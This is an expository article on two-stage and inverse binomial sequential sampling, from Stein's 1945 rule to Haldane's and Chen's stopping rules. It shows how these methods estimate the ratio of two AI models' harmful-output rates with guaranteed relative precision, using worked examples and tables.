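# Two-stage sequential sampling with guaranteed relative precision for comparing the harmful-output rates of two AI models

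## Why a fixed number of outputs cannot guarantee the precision of a ratio

Two-stage sequential sampling is a statistical method for deciding how much data to collect. The investigator takes a small pilot sample, uses it to calculate the size of a second sample, and computes the estimate after collecting the second sample. Charles Stein gave the method its classical form in 1945, for a problem in which no sample size chosen in advance can guarantee the required precision. The same kind of problem arises when an evaluator wants to estimate the ratio of two AI models' harmful-output rates to within, say, 20% of its true value.

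### Violations as yes/no draws

A violation is an output that the evaluation's rules class as harmful. A judge, which may be a person or a program, labels each output as violating or not. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a refusal one time and dangerous instructions another. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful queries to five safety-trained models and drew 10,000 outputs per query. With the randomness switched off and one output per query, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the queries. With 10,000 random outputs per query, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The ordering of two of the models also changed as the number of outputs grew. For many queries, then, the probability of a violation is low but not zero, and a small sample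 will usually contain no violations.

The simplest statistical description treats every output as a toss of a very lopsided coin. Each output of model 1 is a violation with probability p1, each output of model 2 with probability p2, and no output influences any other. Statisticians call such draws Bernoulli trials. (Real evaluations strain both the independence and the assumption that the judge is always right, but the argument here does not need those complications.) The probabilities p1 and p2 are the violation rates, and the quantity of interest is the rate ratio

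θ = p1 / p2.

Medical statisticians call θ the relative risk, and Luis Mendo has developed much of the recent theory. *Estimation of relative risk, odds ratio and their logarithms with guaranteed accuracy* (Mendo, 2025) gives the example of a vaccine trial, in which the two populations are vaccinated and unvaccinated people and the "violation" is catching the disease. The mathematics is the same for AI models, and benchmarks such as *AILuminate* (2025) already grade most systems by such a ratio.

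The running example uses p1 = 0.2% and p2 = 0.05%. On average, model 1 produces a harmful output once in 500 outputs and model 2 once in 2,000, so the ratio θ is 4.

### Absolute and relative error

The error in an estimate of θ can be measured as an amount (absolute error) or as a fraction of the true value (relative error). Relative error is usually what matters for ratios. *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy* (Mendo, 2024) illustrates this with the odds of an event, p/(1−p). A typical error of 0.5 may be adequate if the true odds are 9, but is unacceptable if they are 0.25. Similarly, reporting a rate ratio of 4.5 when the truth is 4 does little harm, but reporting 1 when the truth is 0.5 makes a model that is twice as safe look equally safe.

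Relative precision is also much harder to guarantee than absolute precision, even for a single violation rate. For absolute precision, a formula gives the required number of outputs. *Stopping rules for Monte Carlo methods* (Wu and Kawai, 2025) reviews a rule based on the Hoeffding inequality, which bounds how far the average of independent, bounded draws can stray from its expected value. Under this rule, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) outputs, rounded up, keep the estimated rate within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1−δ, whatever the true rate is. A precision of one percentage point with 95% confidence requires 18,445 outputs. But one percentage point is twenty times the violation rate of model 2 in the running example, so the guarantee is useless there. Tightening ε to 0.01 percentage points, which is 20% of p2, raises the requirement to about 184 million outputs. This is far more than necessary,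 because the inequality does not take into account that rare events vary little in absolute terms. And if p2 were ten times lower than expected, the same 184 million outputs would guarantee a relative precision of only ±200%.

### Two forms of the promise

"An error of at most 20%" cannot hold for every estimate, because an unlucky run is always possible. There are two standard ways to define this requirement precisely. In both, θ̂ denotes the estimate and E denotes the average over all possible runs.

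The mean-square form is

E[(θ̂ − θ)²] / θ² ≤ A for all p1 and p2 strictly between 0 and 1.

A is the target error, and its square root is the typical relative error, so A = 0.04 means 20%. *Efficient estimation of relative risk, odds ratio and their logarithms* (Mendo, 2026) tests estimators at A = 0.01, 0.04 and 0.09 (10%, 20% and 30%) as a range that covers practical use. The running example uses A = 0.04.

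The probability form sets a margin ε and a permitted failure rate δ:

P(|θ̂ − θ| ≤ εθ) ≥ 1 − δ for all p1 and p2 strictly between 0 and 1.

Chen (2007), in *Inverse Sampling for Nonasymptotic Sequential Estimation of Bounded Variable Means*, uses this form for a single mean. Wu and Kawai think error margins of this type are the more natural choice for deciding when to end a simulation, because the threshold is easy to interpret. By contrast, they consider mean squared error central to classical parametric statistics because it splits into the variance of the estimate and the square of its bias. Bias is the difference between the average estimate and the true value, and an estimator is unbiased if its bias is zero at every value of the parameter.

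A mean-square guarantee implies a probability guarantee, though a loose one. If the mean-square relative error is at most A, Chebyshev's inequality shows that the relative error exceeds ε in at most a fraction A/ε² of runs. With A = 0.04, the error exceeds 40% in at most a quarter of runs. At 95% confidence, the inequality guarantees a margin of only 89%, whereas normally distributed errors would give about 39%. A probability guarantee does not imply a mean-square guarantee, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of an enormous error barely changes the probability of exceeding ε but can make the mean-square error very large.

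The difficulty with both forms is that they must hold for all p1 and p2. The evaluator does not know the violation rates before testing, so a guarantee that holds only for some rates may not hold for the models being compared.

### What a given number of outputs buys

Suppose the evaluator draws n1 outputs from model 1 and n2 from model 2 and counts k1 and k2 violations. The obvious estimate is the ratio of the observed rates, (k1/n1)/(k2/n2). To see how accurate it is, write each observed rate as the true rate times one plus a relative error:

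k1/n1 = p1(1 + e1) and k2/n2 = p2(1 + e2).

If each output is a violation with probability p, the number of violations among n independent outputs has variance np(1−p), so the observed rate has variance p(1−p)/n. Dividing by p² gives the variance of the relative error, (1−p)/(np), and the square root of this is the relative standard error. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, calculate from it that measuring an event of probability one in a billion to within 10% takes about 10¹¹ outputs from a single language model.

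For the ratio,

θ̂/θ = (1 + e1)/(1 + e2) ≈ 1 + e1 − e2,

as long as both errors are small. The two models' outputs are independent, so the variances add, and the relative variance of the estimated ratio is approximately

(1−p1)/(n1 p1) + (1−p2)/(n2 p2).

Replacing a curved function by a straight line in this way is what statisticians call the delta method. The evaluator cannot compute the expression directly, since it contains the unknown rates, but can put the observed rates k1/n1 and k2/n2 in their place. The result is 1/k1 − 1/n1 + 1/k2 − 1/n2, which *The Epidemiologic Comparison of Two Correlated Relative Risks* derives as the variance of the logarithm of the relative risk. (A small absolute change in log θ is the same thing as a small relative change in θ, so the two agree.) When violations are rare, n is hundreds or thousands of times larger than k and the terms in 1/n hardly count.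 What remains is

relative variance ≈ 1/k1 + 1/k2.

So the precision of the comparison depends on the number of violations the evaluator has seen, and hardly at all on the number of harmless outputs. The model with fewer violations contributes most of the error. If model 2 has produced only four violations, 1/k2 is 0.25 and the typical error is 50%, even if model 1 has produced ten thousand.

In the running example, 10,000 outputs per model produce on average 20 violations from model 1 and 5 from model 2. The approximation gives a variance of 1/20 + 1/5 = 0.25, which corresponds to a typical error of about 50%. Four fifths of that variance comes from model 2. If an evaluator knew both rates, they could calculate that meeting A = 0.04 requires about 62,500 outputs per model, with about 125 violations expected from model 1 and 31 from model 2.

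The 50% figure understates the error of the 10,000-output design. The approximation assumed a small e2, but with five expected violations e2 is often not small. In about one run in eight, model 2 produces two or fewer violations, and if model 1 produces its usual 20, the estimated ratio is at least 10 instead of 4. In about 0.7% of runs, model 2 produces no violations and the estimate requires division by zero. The usual correction, as *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* describes it, is to add 0.5 to each of the four counts (violations and non-violations for both models). With 20 violations against none, the corrected ratio is 20.5/0.5 = 41. If the evaluator applies the correction in every run, the true relative mean squared error is about 1.05, four times the approximate value, and more than three quarters of it comes from the few runs in which model 2 produces zero or one violation.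 The 50% figure describes an ordinary run fairly well, but a guarantee on mean squared error must also account for these rare runs.

Mendo obtains the expression (1−p1)/(n1 p1) + (1−p2)/(n2 p2) in another way, as the Cramér–Rao bound, a general lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates. No unbiased estimate based on n1 and n2 outputs can have a smaller relative variance, so the expression is a natural benchmark for better designs. It is a slightly odd benchmark, though, because no unbiased estimate of θ exists when the sample sizes are fixed. The probability of each possible record of n1 + n2 yes/no outcomes is a polynomial in p1 and p2, so the average of any estimate is also a polynomial. That average cannot always equal p1/p2, which grows without limit as p2 goes to zero, while a polynomial stays finite. *On the Non-Existence of Unbiased Estimators in Constrained Estimation Problems*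 (2016) recounts the same argument for the odds p/(1−p).

### Why no fixed or capped sample works

With a fixed number of outputs, no estimation formula can guarantee that the total error stays within the target. If one could, a little bias would be tolerable.

Suppose the evaluator never draws more than N outputs from either model. This covers both a fixed sample of N and flexible plans with a ceiling, such as continuing until each model has produced 30 violations but giving up at a million outputs. The evaluator may use any formula to turn the data into an estimate. Now suppose p1 stays fixed while p2 falls towards zero.

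The chance that N outputs of model 2 contain no violation is (1−p2)^N, which tends to 1. In runs of that kind the estimate can depend only on what model 1 did. A record of at most N yes/no outcomes can take only finitely many forms, so among the estimates that the evaluator might report in these runs there is a largest one. Call it M. It depends on N and on the formula, but not on p2. Meanwhile θ = p1/p2 grows without limit. Once θ is larger than M, every run without a violation from model 2 underestimates θ by a fraction of at least 1 − M/θ, and therefore

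E[(θ̂ − θ)²] / θ² ≥ (1−p2)^N × (1 − M/θ)².

Both factors on the right tend to 1 as p2 falls, so the relative mean squared error tends to 1 or more. A fixed number of outputs therefore cannot guarantee any target below 1. The probability form of the guarantee also fails, because for any margin ε below 100%, the chance of missing by more than ε tends to 1.

A relative mean squared error of 1 is poor, because an evaluator can achieve it by always reporting "θ = 0" without running either model.

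The table extends the running example to smaller values of p2, with 10,000 outputs per model and p1 fixed at 0.2%. The last column compares the true ratio with 41, the patched estimate when model 1 produces 20 violations and model 2 produces none.

| p2 | True θ | Expected violations, model 2 | Chance of seeing none | 41 as a multiple of θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 4 | 5 | 0.7% | 10 |
| 0.01% | 20 | 1 | 37% | 2 |
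| 0.001% | 200 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.2 |
| 0.0001% | 2,000 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.02 |

Somewhere between the second and third rows, 41 is the right answer, but only by coincidence. In the bottom row, the evaluator almost always reports something near 41 when the true ratio is 2,000, and would report the same if it were 20,000. A different patch would cause large errors at other values of p2. For example, an evaluator who reported 2,000 whenever model 2 produced no harmful outputs would be exactly right in 99% of runs in the bottom row, but would be wrong by a factor of 500 in 0.7% of runs at p2 = 0.05%. Those runs alone put the relative mean squared error at that rate above 1,600.

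The matching argument for model 1 holds p2 fixed and lets p1 fall, so that θ tends to zero. The probability that model 1 shows no violations then tends to 1, and when it shows none, the estimate depends only on model 2's outputs. An estimate of zero has a relative error of 100%, however small θ is. Any nonzero estimate stays the same as θ shrinks, so its relative error grows without limit. The relative mean squared error therefore again tends to at least 1. In the running example, suppose p1 were one in ten million, model 1 showed no violations and model 2 showed its usual five. The plain estimate would be 0 and the patched one 0.5/5.5, or about 0.09, while the true ratio would be 0.0002.

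The argument assumed a cap on both samples for convenience, but a cap on one is enough to rule out guaranteed precision, even if the other model is sampled without limit. If only model 2's sample is capped, the estimates from runs in which model 2 produces no harmful outputs may have no largest value. Their distribution still does not depend on p2, however, so nearly all of them fall far below θ once θ is large enough. The same reasoning applies if only model 1's sample is capped.

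### Knowing a floor for the rates

A fixed sample can be large enough if the evaluator knows in advance that neither violation rate is below some positive floor. With a floor of 0.01%, the approximation gives a requirement of about 500,000 outputs per model for A = 0.04, eight times what the actual rates in the running example require. Chen points out that a loose lower bound makes the sample size very conservative in this way, and that a reasonably tight one is usually hard to find because the rate is what the study is trying to estimate. Wu and Kawai identify the lack of a lower bound as the obstacle to extending the Hoeffding rule from absolute to relative error.

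A floor on the harmful-output rate seems especially hard to justify for AI models. Developers train models to produce harmful outputs less often, so a floor based on last year's models may be too high for this year's. The sample size would then no longer guarantee the precision, and readers couldn't tell this from the sample size alone.

Without a floor, the number of outputs has to depend on the outputs themselves. The evaluator needs a stopping rule, fixed beforehand, for deciding from the data seen so far whether to continue. *Unbiased and Efficient Log-Likelihood Estimation with Inverse Binomial Sampling* (2020) describes two sampling policies, which are to draw a set number of samples or to keep drawing until a success (here, a violation) appears. The second policy has no upper limit on the sample size, and the proof shows that any rule that guarantees the precision at every rate must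 also have no upper limit. If a model's violation rate p is above zero, a violation eventually appears with probability 1, after 1/p outputs on average, which is 2,000 for model 2 in the running example. But no budget set in advance is certain to be enough. The approximation 1/k1 + 1/k2 suggests waiting for a set number of violations from each model, which is the idea behind inverse binomial sampling.

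## Stein's two-stage rule and its first extensions, 1940–1966

Statisticians first proved that some problems need a data-dependent sample size for estimating the mean of a normal distribution, which is simpler than estimating the rate of rare violations. The difficulty with the normal mean is that the variance could be arbitrarily large. Stein's two-stage rule solves that problem completely, but it fails for violations because their rate could be arbitrarily small.

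### Dantzig's impossibility result

An investigator takes n measurements from a normal distribution with unknown mean µ and unknown variance σ², and wants to test "Student's" hypothesis that µ equals a stated value µ0. The test has a false-alarm rate (the chance of rejecting the hypothesis when it is true) and a power (the chance of rejecting it when µ has some other value). Ideally the investigator would know the power in advance, for instance that the test has a 90% chance of detecting a shift of half a unit. Dantzig (1940), in *On the Non-Existence of Tests of "Student's" Hypothesis*, proved that no useful test with a fixed n has a power independent of σ.

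When n is fixed and σ grows, the measurements spread out so widely that a shift of half a unit hardly changes their distribution, and the power falls towards the false-alarm rate. A test whose power does not depend on σ must therefore have power equal to the false-alarm rate everywhere, and the investigator could do as well by ignoring the data and rejecting at random.

The same reasoning rules out a confidence interval of prescribed width. An interval that extends a distance d either side of a centre calculated from the data is 2d long, so it can contain at most one of 100 possible means spaced 3d apart. When σ is large enough, the data have almost the same distribution under all 100 means, so the 100 coverage probabilities add up to little more than 1, and at least one of them is about 1% or less. Connell (1966), in *Some Two-Step Sampling Procedures*, credits Dantzig with the first proof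 that some sample-size problems have no one-step solution.

### Stein's rule, step by step

Jerzy Neyman posed the problem of the fixed-width interval, and Charles Stein solved it in his doctoral thesis (Institute of Mathematical Statistics, *Obituary*, 2017). Stein published the rule in 1945. The investigator first chooses the half-width d, the permitted failure rate δ and a pilot size n0 of at least 2, then proceeds as follows.

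1. Take n0 pilot observations and calculate their variance s², which is the sum of squared deviations from the pilot mean divided by n0 − 1.
2. Look up t, the value that a variable with Student's t distribution at n0 − 1 degrees of freedom exceeds in absolute size with probability δ.
3. Set the total sample size N to t²s²/d², rounded up, or to n0 if that is larger.
4. Take the remaining N − n0 observations, average all N, and report that average ± d.

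If the investigator knew σ², the required number of observations would be z²σ²/d², where z is the corresponding value for the normal distribution (1.645 at 90% confidence). Stein's formula replaces σ² with its estimate, and replaces z with the larger number t to allow for the error in that estimate.

Mukhopadhyay and Chattopadhyay (2011), in *On Two-Stage Fixed-Width Confidence Interval Procedures for the Mean*, simulated a case in which the true variance is 4 and the investigator, who does not know this, wants to estimate the mean to within ±0.5 with 90% confidence. If the variance were known, the required sample size would be 1.645² × 4/0.25 = 43.3, rounded up to 44. Suppose a pilot of 10 observations gives s² = 5. With 9 degrees of freedom, t is 1.833, so t²s²/d² = 1.833² × 5/0.25 = 67.2, and the investigator takes 58 more observations for a total of 68. If the pilot had given s² = 2.5,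 the total would have been 34.

### Why the coverage holds

The proof depends on a special property of normal data: the mean and variance of a sample are independent. Learning that s² is 2.5 or 5 therefore gives no information about whether the pilot mean is too high or too low. The second-stage observations don't depend on s² either. Once s² is known, N is just a number, and the average X̄ of all N observations is normal with mean µ and variance σ²/N. It follows that

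Z = √N (X̄ − µ)/σ

has a standard normal distribution whatever value s² took, so Z is independent of s². Dividing Z by s/σ gives

T = √N (X̄ − µ)/s.

This is a standard normal variable divided by an independent estimate of its scale with n0 − 1 degrees of freedom, which is the definition of Student's t. As New York University's *Two stage procedures* points out, the result holds for any way of choosing the second-stage size from s. Stein's choice makes N at least t²s²/d², so d√N/s is at least t, and

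P(|X̄ − µ| ≤ d) = P(|T| ≤ d√N/s) ≥ P(|T| ≤ t) = 1 − δ.

Neither µ nor σ appears in the final probability, so the guarantee holds for all values of both.

The 90% chance is an average over possible pilots. In the worked example, an investigator whose pilot gave s² = 2.5 stops at 34 observations and has only about an 85% chance of being within 0.5 of the truth, while one whose pilot gave s² = 5 has a 96% chance. The investigator cannot tell which case applies, but using the t distribution gives the correct average.

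The argument holds only if s² is calculated from the pilot alone. Because N depends on the pilot variance, a variance recalculated from all N observations does not have the distribution that the t table is based on. *On the Determination of Sample Size from the Two Sample Theoritical Formulation* (Kitagawa, Kitahara and colleagues, 1953) recalls that the statistician A. M. Mood analysed a pooled sample of this kind and later acknowledged having overlooked that its size was random. The paper's alternative is to calculate the interval from a fresh second sample, using that sample's variance. The width of the interval then varies, and the investigator can only make it probable that the width stays below the target.

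### What the guarantee costs

Stein's rule uses the second-stage observations to estimate the mean but not the variance. Even if the second stage has 1,000 observations, the interval depends on a variance estimated from the first 10. A small pilot makes t larger, which raises the required sample size. With a pilot of only 2, t is 6.31 at 90% confidence, and the worked example would need about 640 observations on average instead of 44. Mukhopadhyay and Chattopadhyay's simulations show that this increase shrinks quickly as the pilot grows. Each row of the table summarises 100,000 runs.

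| Pilot size | t | Average total | Average as a multiple of 43.3 | Largest total in any run | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.83 | 54.3 | 1.25 | 224 | 90.1% |
| 15 | 1.76 | 50.2 | 1.16 | 180 | 90.2% |
| 20 | 1.73 | 48.4 | 1.12 | 143 | 90.3% |
| 30 | 1.70 | 47.0 | 1.08 | 119 | 90.3% |

The largest total sample sizes matter to anyone with a budget, because a pilot of 10 observations occasionally gives a variance estimate several times too large. The investigator then has to collect far more data than the problem needs.

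A pilot can be too large, because the investigator can't undo observations that turn out to be unnecessary. With a pilot of 60, the total sample here would be at least 60. If the true variance were 1 instead of 4, 11 observations would be enough, so even the pilot of 30 would be almost three times as large as necessary.

Stein gave no advice on the size of the pilot. Seelbinder (1953), in *On Stein's Two-stage Sampling Scheme*, supplied a method and tables for choosing it to make the expected total sample size as small as possible. Moshman (1958), in *A Method for Selecting the Size of the Initial Sample*, added a second criterion, an upper percentage point of the total sample size (the total that only, say, 5% of runs would exceed). This protects against the very long runs in the table. Both criteria depend on the variance, which the pilot is meant to estimate. Connell notes that both methods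 need at least a rough range for the variance, and suggests that a proper solution might require a third, even earlier step. Moshman conservatively recommended a large pilot for an investigator with no idea of the variance.

A known lower limit on σ helps in choosing the pilot size. Mukhopadhyay and Chattopadhyay describe a 1997 modification by Mukhopadhyay and Duggan that sets the pilot to the number of observations that would be enough if σ equaled that limit. In the example, where the true σ is 2, a limit of 1.65 gives the pilot of 30 in the table. The limit only saves observations, and the guarantee holds without it, unlike the guarantee for a fixed sample of AI outputs.

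To avoid this waste, Stein also studied a version in 1949 in which the investigator takes observations one at a time, updates the variance estimate after each, and stops once the sample seems large enough. According to *Charles Stein*, a National University of Singapore lecture on this work, the expected total exceeds the known-variance requirement by only about (1 + z²)/2 observations when d is small, or roughly two at 90% confidence. But the coverage is only approximately 90%. The two-stage rule needs more observations, but its guarantee is exact and the investigator makes only one decision along the way.

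### Chapman's tests on a ratio of means

Five years after Stein's paper, Chapman (1950) extended the method to ratios of means in *Some two Sample Tests*. The test was whether m1 = k·m2 for a stated k, where m1 and m2 are the means of two normal populations with unknown, possibly different variances. Chapman expected values of k other than 1 to come up often, for instance when a buyer compares two products with different costs. An extension of Dantzig's result shows that no useful single-sample test has a power independent of the two variances.

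Chapman's solution applies Stein's procedure to each population, in a slightly different form from the one above. With the plain average, rounding N up to a whole number makes the coverage a little higher than necessary, and the exact excess depends on σ. To remove that dependence, Stein's exact version gives the observations unequal weights, chosen so that the weighted average has the form

µ + c·T,

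where c is a constant set in advance and T has Student's t distribution. GlobalSpec's *Sequential Statistics* describes this as having to "waste" a small part of the information in the sample, and recommends the plain average for practical interval estimation.

For a ratio, the investigator sets the first population's constant to k times the second's, so that c1 = k·c2. Subtracting k times the second average from the first and dividing by c1 then gives

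T1 − T2 + (m1 − k·m2)/c1.

If the hypothesis is true, the last term is zero, leaving the difference of two t variables, whose distribution the investigator can tabulate. If it is false, the only unknown that affects the power is m1 − k·m2.

Chapman's test controls an absolute error, even though its hypothesis is about a ratio. If k = 3 and the means are 4 and 1, the true ratio is 4 and the departure m1 − k·m2 is 1. With means of 0.4 and 0.1, the ratio is still 4, but the departure is only 0.1, and the same constants give a much weaker test. Restoring the power would require constants one-tenth as large and, at the same variances, about a hundred times as many observations. The investigator would have to know the size of m2 to plan for this. The test also checks only whether the ratio equals k and does not estimate the ratio.

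### Unbiased estimates with a prescribed variance

Stein and Chapman both assumed normally distributed data. *Estimates with Prescribed Variance Based on Two-Stage Sampling* (Birnbaum and Healy, 1960) extended two-stage sampling to many other distributions. The method gives an unbiased estimate whose variance is at most a prescribed bound B. Birnbaum and Healy applied it to the means of several distributions, including the binomial (the number of violations in a fixed number of outputs) and the Poisson (the number of rare events when there is no fixed maximum).

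A version for violation rates shows how such a rule can work. The evaluator draws a pilot of m outputs, counts k violations, and then draws n fresh outputs, where

n = (k + 1) / ((m + 1)B), rounded up.

The estimate is the violation rate in the fresh outputs alone. For any given n its average is p, so it is unbiased. Its variance is p(1−p) times the average of 1/n, and summing over the possible values of k gives

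average of 1/(k + 1) = [1 − (1−p)^(m+1)] / ((m + 1)p).

The unknown p in the denominator cancels the p in the variance, leaving at most B(1−p)[1 − (1−p)^(m+1)], which is below B for every p. Connell's table of sample sizes for the Poisson version of Birnbaum and Healy's method follows the same pattern, with m in place of m + 1.

This version discards the pilot outputs, whereas Stein's rule kept the pilot observations in the final average. Stein could keep them because a normal sample's mean is independent of its variance. With violations, the pilot count determines both the pilot's rate and the size of the second sample. A pilot with unusually few violations leads to a small second sample, which does little to correct the low rate, while a pilot with unusually many leads to a large one that dilutes the excess. Pooling the two samples would therefore bias the estimate downwards. Connell's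 procedures also ignore the pilot once it has set the sample size, and Connell listed using the pilot data as an unsolved problem.

A bound on the variance also gives a probability guarantee through Chebyshev's inequality, but the guarantee requires a large sample. For Poisson counts, Connell reduced the sample size by calculating an upper confidence limit for the mean from the pilot and choosing the second sample's size as if the mean were that high. In one example, 56 irradiated flower petals averaged 2.23 discoloured sectors each. To estimate the mean to within 0.2 with 95% confidence, Birnbaum and Healy's method with Chebyshev's inequality requires about 1,125 more petals, Connell's procedure requires 285, and a refinement of Connell's procedure requires 250.

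Samuel (1966), in *Estimators with Prescribed Bound on the Variance for the Parameters*, returned to the binomial and Poisson cases, again using two-stage sampling to bound the variance. Hu (2025), in *Unbiased estimators of binomial N with bounded variance based on two-stage sampling*, uses the same approach to estimate an unknown number of trials.

Birnbaum and Healy, Connell's Poisson procedure and Samuel all control absolute error, so they have the same weakness as the Hoeffding rule when violations are rare. In the running example, a typical error of 20% of model 2's rate corresponds to a B of 10⁻⁸. If a pilot of 10,000 outputs contains the expected five violations, the formula above gives a fresh sample of about 60,000 outputs, which is reasonable. But with the same B and a true rate of 0.005%, the typical error would be about 125% of the rate. To guarantee a typical error of 20% at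 every rate, the evaluator would have to set B to 0.04p², which requires knowing p.

Stein's ideas have a version for relative error. The National University of Singapore lecture describes a rule for a normal mean µ with known variance 1, intended to give an interval no longer than a fraction ε of |µ|. The investigator stops sampling when the absolute value of the sum of the n observations so far first reaches (z/ε)√n, where z is a suitable normal quantile. This takes longer when |µ| is smaller. The interval is approximate, and the approximation requires that |µ| is not too small.

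### A pilot with no violations

Stein's rule can fall far short of its intended coverage when applied directly to outputs scored 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Suppose an evaluator wants to estimate model 2's violation rate to within 0.01 percentage points with 95% confidence and starts with a pilot of 1,000 outputs. If the true rate is 0.05%, the chance that the pilot contains no violations is 0.9995^1000, or about 61%. In that case s² = 0, so t²s²/d² = 0 and the rule requires no outputs beyond the pilot. The evaluator stops and reports a rate of 0 ± 0.01 percentage points, which excludes the true rate. The coverage is therefore at most about 39%, rather than 95%.

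If the pilot contains a single violation, the estimated variance rises to 0.001 and the required total to about 385,000 outputs, twice the 192,000 that an evaluator who knew the rate would calculate. Making d a fraction of the observed rate doesn't help, because a pilot with no violations then gives 0/0, so the sample size is undefined.

Stein's proof fails for yes/no scores in two places. Their mean and variance are not independent, since the observed rate determines the observed variance. More importantly, the proof requires the distribution of s²/σ² to be the same for every σ. With normal data, that distribution depends only on n0. A pilot of 10 estimates the variance with a typical relative error of 47%, whatever σ is, and the t table can correct for that. With violations, the distribution depends on the unknown rate p, so no table can correct for the error. When p is small enough, nearly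 every pilot contains no violations, and s²/σ² is 0.

The version of Birnbaum and Healy's method above adds 1 to the violation count, so it still works when the pilot contains no violations. After 10,000 outputs without a violation, it requires about 10,000 more at B = 10⁻⁸. This is enough for the absolute guarantee, but no adjustment of this kind can give a relative one, because the total sample size is still capped. A pilot of m outputs can contain only 0 to m violations, so any formula that turns the count into a finite second sample has a largest possible result. Stein's rule has no such cap for normal data, because s² can be arbitrarily large. Mendo's two-stage rule of 2025 removes the cap for violations by continuing the pilot until each model has produced a set number of them.

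## Stopping after a set number of violations, 1945–2022

In 1945, the year Stein published the two-stage rule, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed a sampling method that suits rare events and has no upper limit on sample size. *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (Haldane, 1945) uses the example of counting blood cells to estimate the fraction p that belong to a particular type. A count of 1,000 cells might give 20% ± 1.3% for a common type, which is more precise than many purposes require. For a rare type it might give 1% ± 0.31%, which does not differ significantly from an estimate of 2%. To get a standard error of 10% of the true fraction, the sample must contain 100(1−p) cells of the type, or about 100 if the type is rare. The total number of cells needed can't be known in advance, so the observer keeps counting until the hundredth cell of the rare type appears.

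### Haldane's rule

The evaluator of an AI model can do the same with violations. They choose a number r, draw outputs until the r-th violation appears, and record the total number of outputs, N. Statisticians call this inverse binomial sampling because ordinary binomial sampling fixes the number of outputs and counts the violations. At a violation rate of p, each violation takes 1/p outputs on average, so N averages r/p. With r = 27, that is 13,500 outputs for model 1 of the running example (p1 = 0.2%) and 54,000 for model 2 (p2 = 0.05%).

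The obvious estimate, r/N, is too high on average, because sampling always ends on a violation. The bias is worst for r = 1. At a true rate of 0.05%, the average of 1/N is about 7.6 times the rate, since a violation that happens to come early produces an enormous estimate. In *On a method of estimating frequencies* (Haldane, 1945), the estimate is instead

(r − 1)/(N − 1),

which leaves out the final output, the one that was bound to be a violation. This estimate is unbiased for any r of at least 2. To see why, start from the probability that sampling ends at output n:

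P(N = n) = C(n−1, r−1) p^r (1−p)^(n−r).

Here C(n−1, r−1) counts the ways to place the other r − 1 violations among the first n − 1 outputs. Multiplying by (r−1)/(n−1) turns C(n−1, r−1) into C(n−2, r−2), and the result is p times the probability that the (r−1)-th violation arrives at output n − 1. Those probabilities sum to 1 over all n, so the average estimate is exactly p.

The method is also used outside the laboratory. The National Academies' *Data and Management Strategies for Recreational Fisheries with Annual Catch Limits* (2021) explains it for fisheries managers estimating how common a rare species is. If the twentieth fish of the species is the 10,000th fish caught, the estimated share is 19/9,999, or 0.19%, with a standard error of about 24% of the estimate.

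### Why the rate almost drops out

With a fixed number of outputs n, the relative variance of the observed rate is (1−p)/(np), which grows without limit as p falls. Under Haldane's rule, N has mean r/p and standard deviation √(r(1−p))/p. Dividing the second by the first gives

√((1−p)/r).

The p in the denominator has cancelled, so p now appears only in the factor 1−p, which is close to 1 when violations are rare. If violations become ten times rarer, the wait for each one becomes about ten times longer, so the spread of N grows roughly in proportion to its average.

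This describes N, while the promise concerns the estimate, which has N − 1 in its denominator. The argument that proved the estimate unbiased also shows that, for r of at least 3,

E[(r−1)(r−2) / ((N−1)(N−2))] = p².

Since 1/(N−1)² is smaller than 1/((N−1)(N−2)), the average of the squared estimate is below p²(r−1)/(r−2). Subtracting p² and dividing by p² gives

relative variance < (r−1)/(r−2) − 1 = 1/(r−2), at every p.

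In *Estimation of a probability with optimum guaranteed confidence in inverse binomial sampling*, Mendo and Hernando (2010) cite proofs of this bound going back to 1976. Mendo used a slightly sharper version, (1−p)/(r−2+2p), for the odds. The table uses this version to compare r = 27 with a fixed sample of 50,000 outputs.

| True rate | Average outputs, r = 27 | Typical error, r = 27 (at most) | Typical error, 50,000 outputs |
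|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 270 | 18.9% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 2,700 | 19.9% | 4.4% |
| 0.05% | 54,000 | 20.0% | 20% |
| 0.0005% | 5.4 million | 20.0% | 200% |

The fixed sample is far too large in the first row and far too small in the last. With Haldane's rule, the error stays nearly constant, but the number of outputs varies by a factor of 20,000.

The requirement that r be at least 3 cannot be dropped, because with r = 2 the relative variance is ln(1/p)/(1−p) − 1, which has no upper limit as p falls. At p = 0.05% it is 6.6, which corresponds to a typical error of 257%. The National Academies' table lists 141% as the limit for two fish (r = 2) because it uses Haldane's approximate variance. By 20 fish the approximation is excellent, giving 23.54% where the bound gives 23.57%.

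### How many violations each promise needs

To meet the mean-square guarantee for a single rate, the evaluator needs 1/(r−2) ≤ A, so r must be at least 2 + 1/A. With A = 0.04, this gives r = 27. An evaluator who already knew model 2's rate could reach the same typical error of 20% with a fixed sample of about 50,000 outputs. Not knowing the rate therefore requires only about 8% more outputs on average.

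The probability promise is more demanding. Suppose the evaluator wants an error within 20% with 95% probability, so ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05. The quickest calculation treats the relative error as normally distributed with standard deviation 1/√r. A normal variable stays within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, so

1.96/√r = 0.2, which gives r = (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96.

This is an approximation and guarantees nothing. Chebyshev's inequality does give a guarantee, provided that

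1/((r−2) × 0.2²) ≤ 0.05, which gives r = 2 + 1/(0.04 × 0.05) = 502.

Chen (2019), in *Probability Estimation with Truncated Inverse Binomial Sampling*, proved a much better bound. The evaluator stops as soon as the number of violations exceeds

(1+ε) ln(2/δ) / [(1+ε) ln(1+ε) − ε]

and reports that number divided by N. At ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.05 the numerator is 1.2 × 3.689 = 4.427 and the denominator is 1.2 × 0.18232 − 0.2 = 0.01879. Their ratio is 235.6, so the evaluator waits for 236 violations. (The same paper has a rule that accepts a small absolute error as an alternative.)

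Chen's bound has a bigger advantage when the permitted failure rate δ is small, because it depends on δ only through a logarithm. Lowering δ from 5% to 0.1% raises Chen's count from 236 to 486, but it raises Chebyshev's count, which is inversely proportional to δ, from 502 to 25,002.
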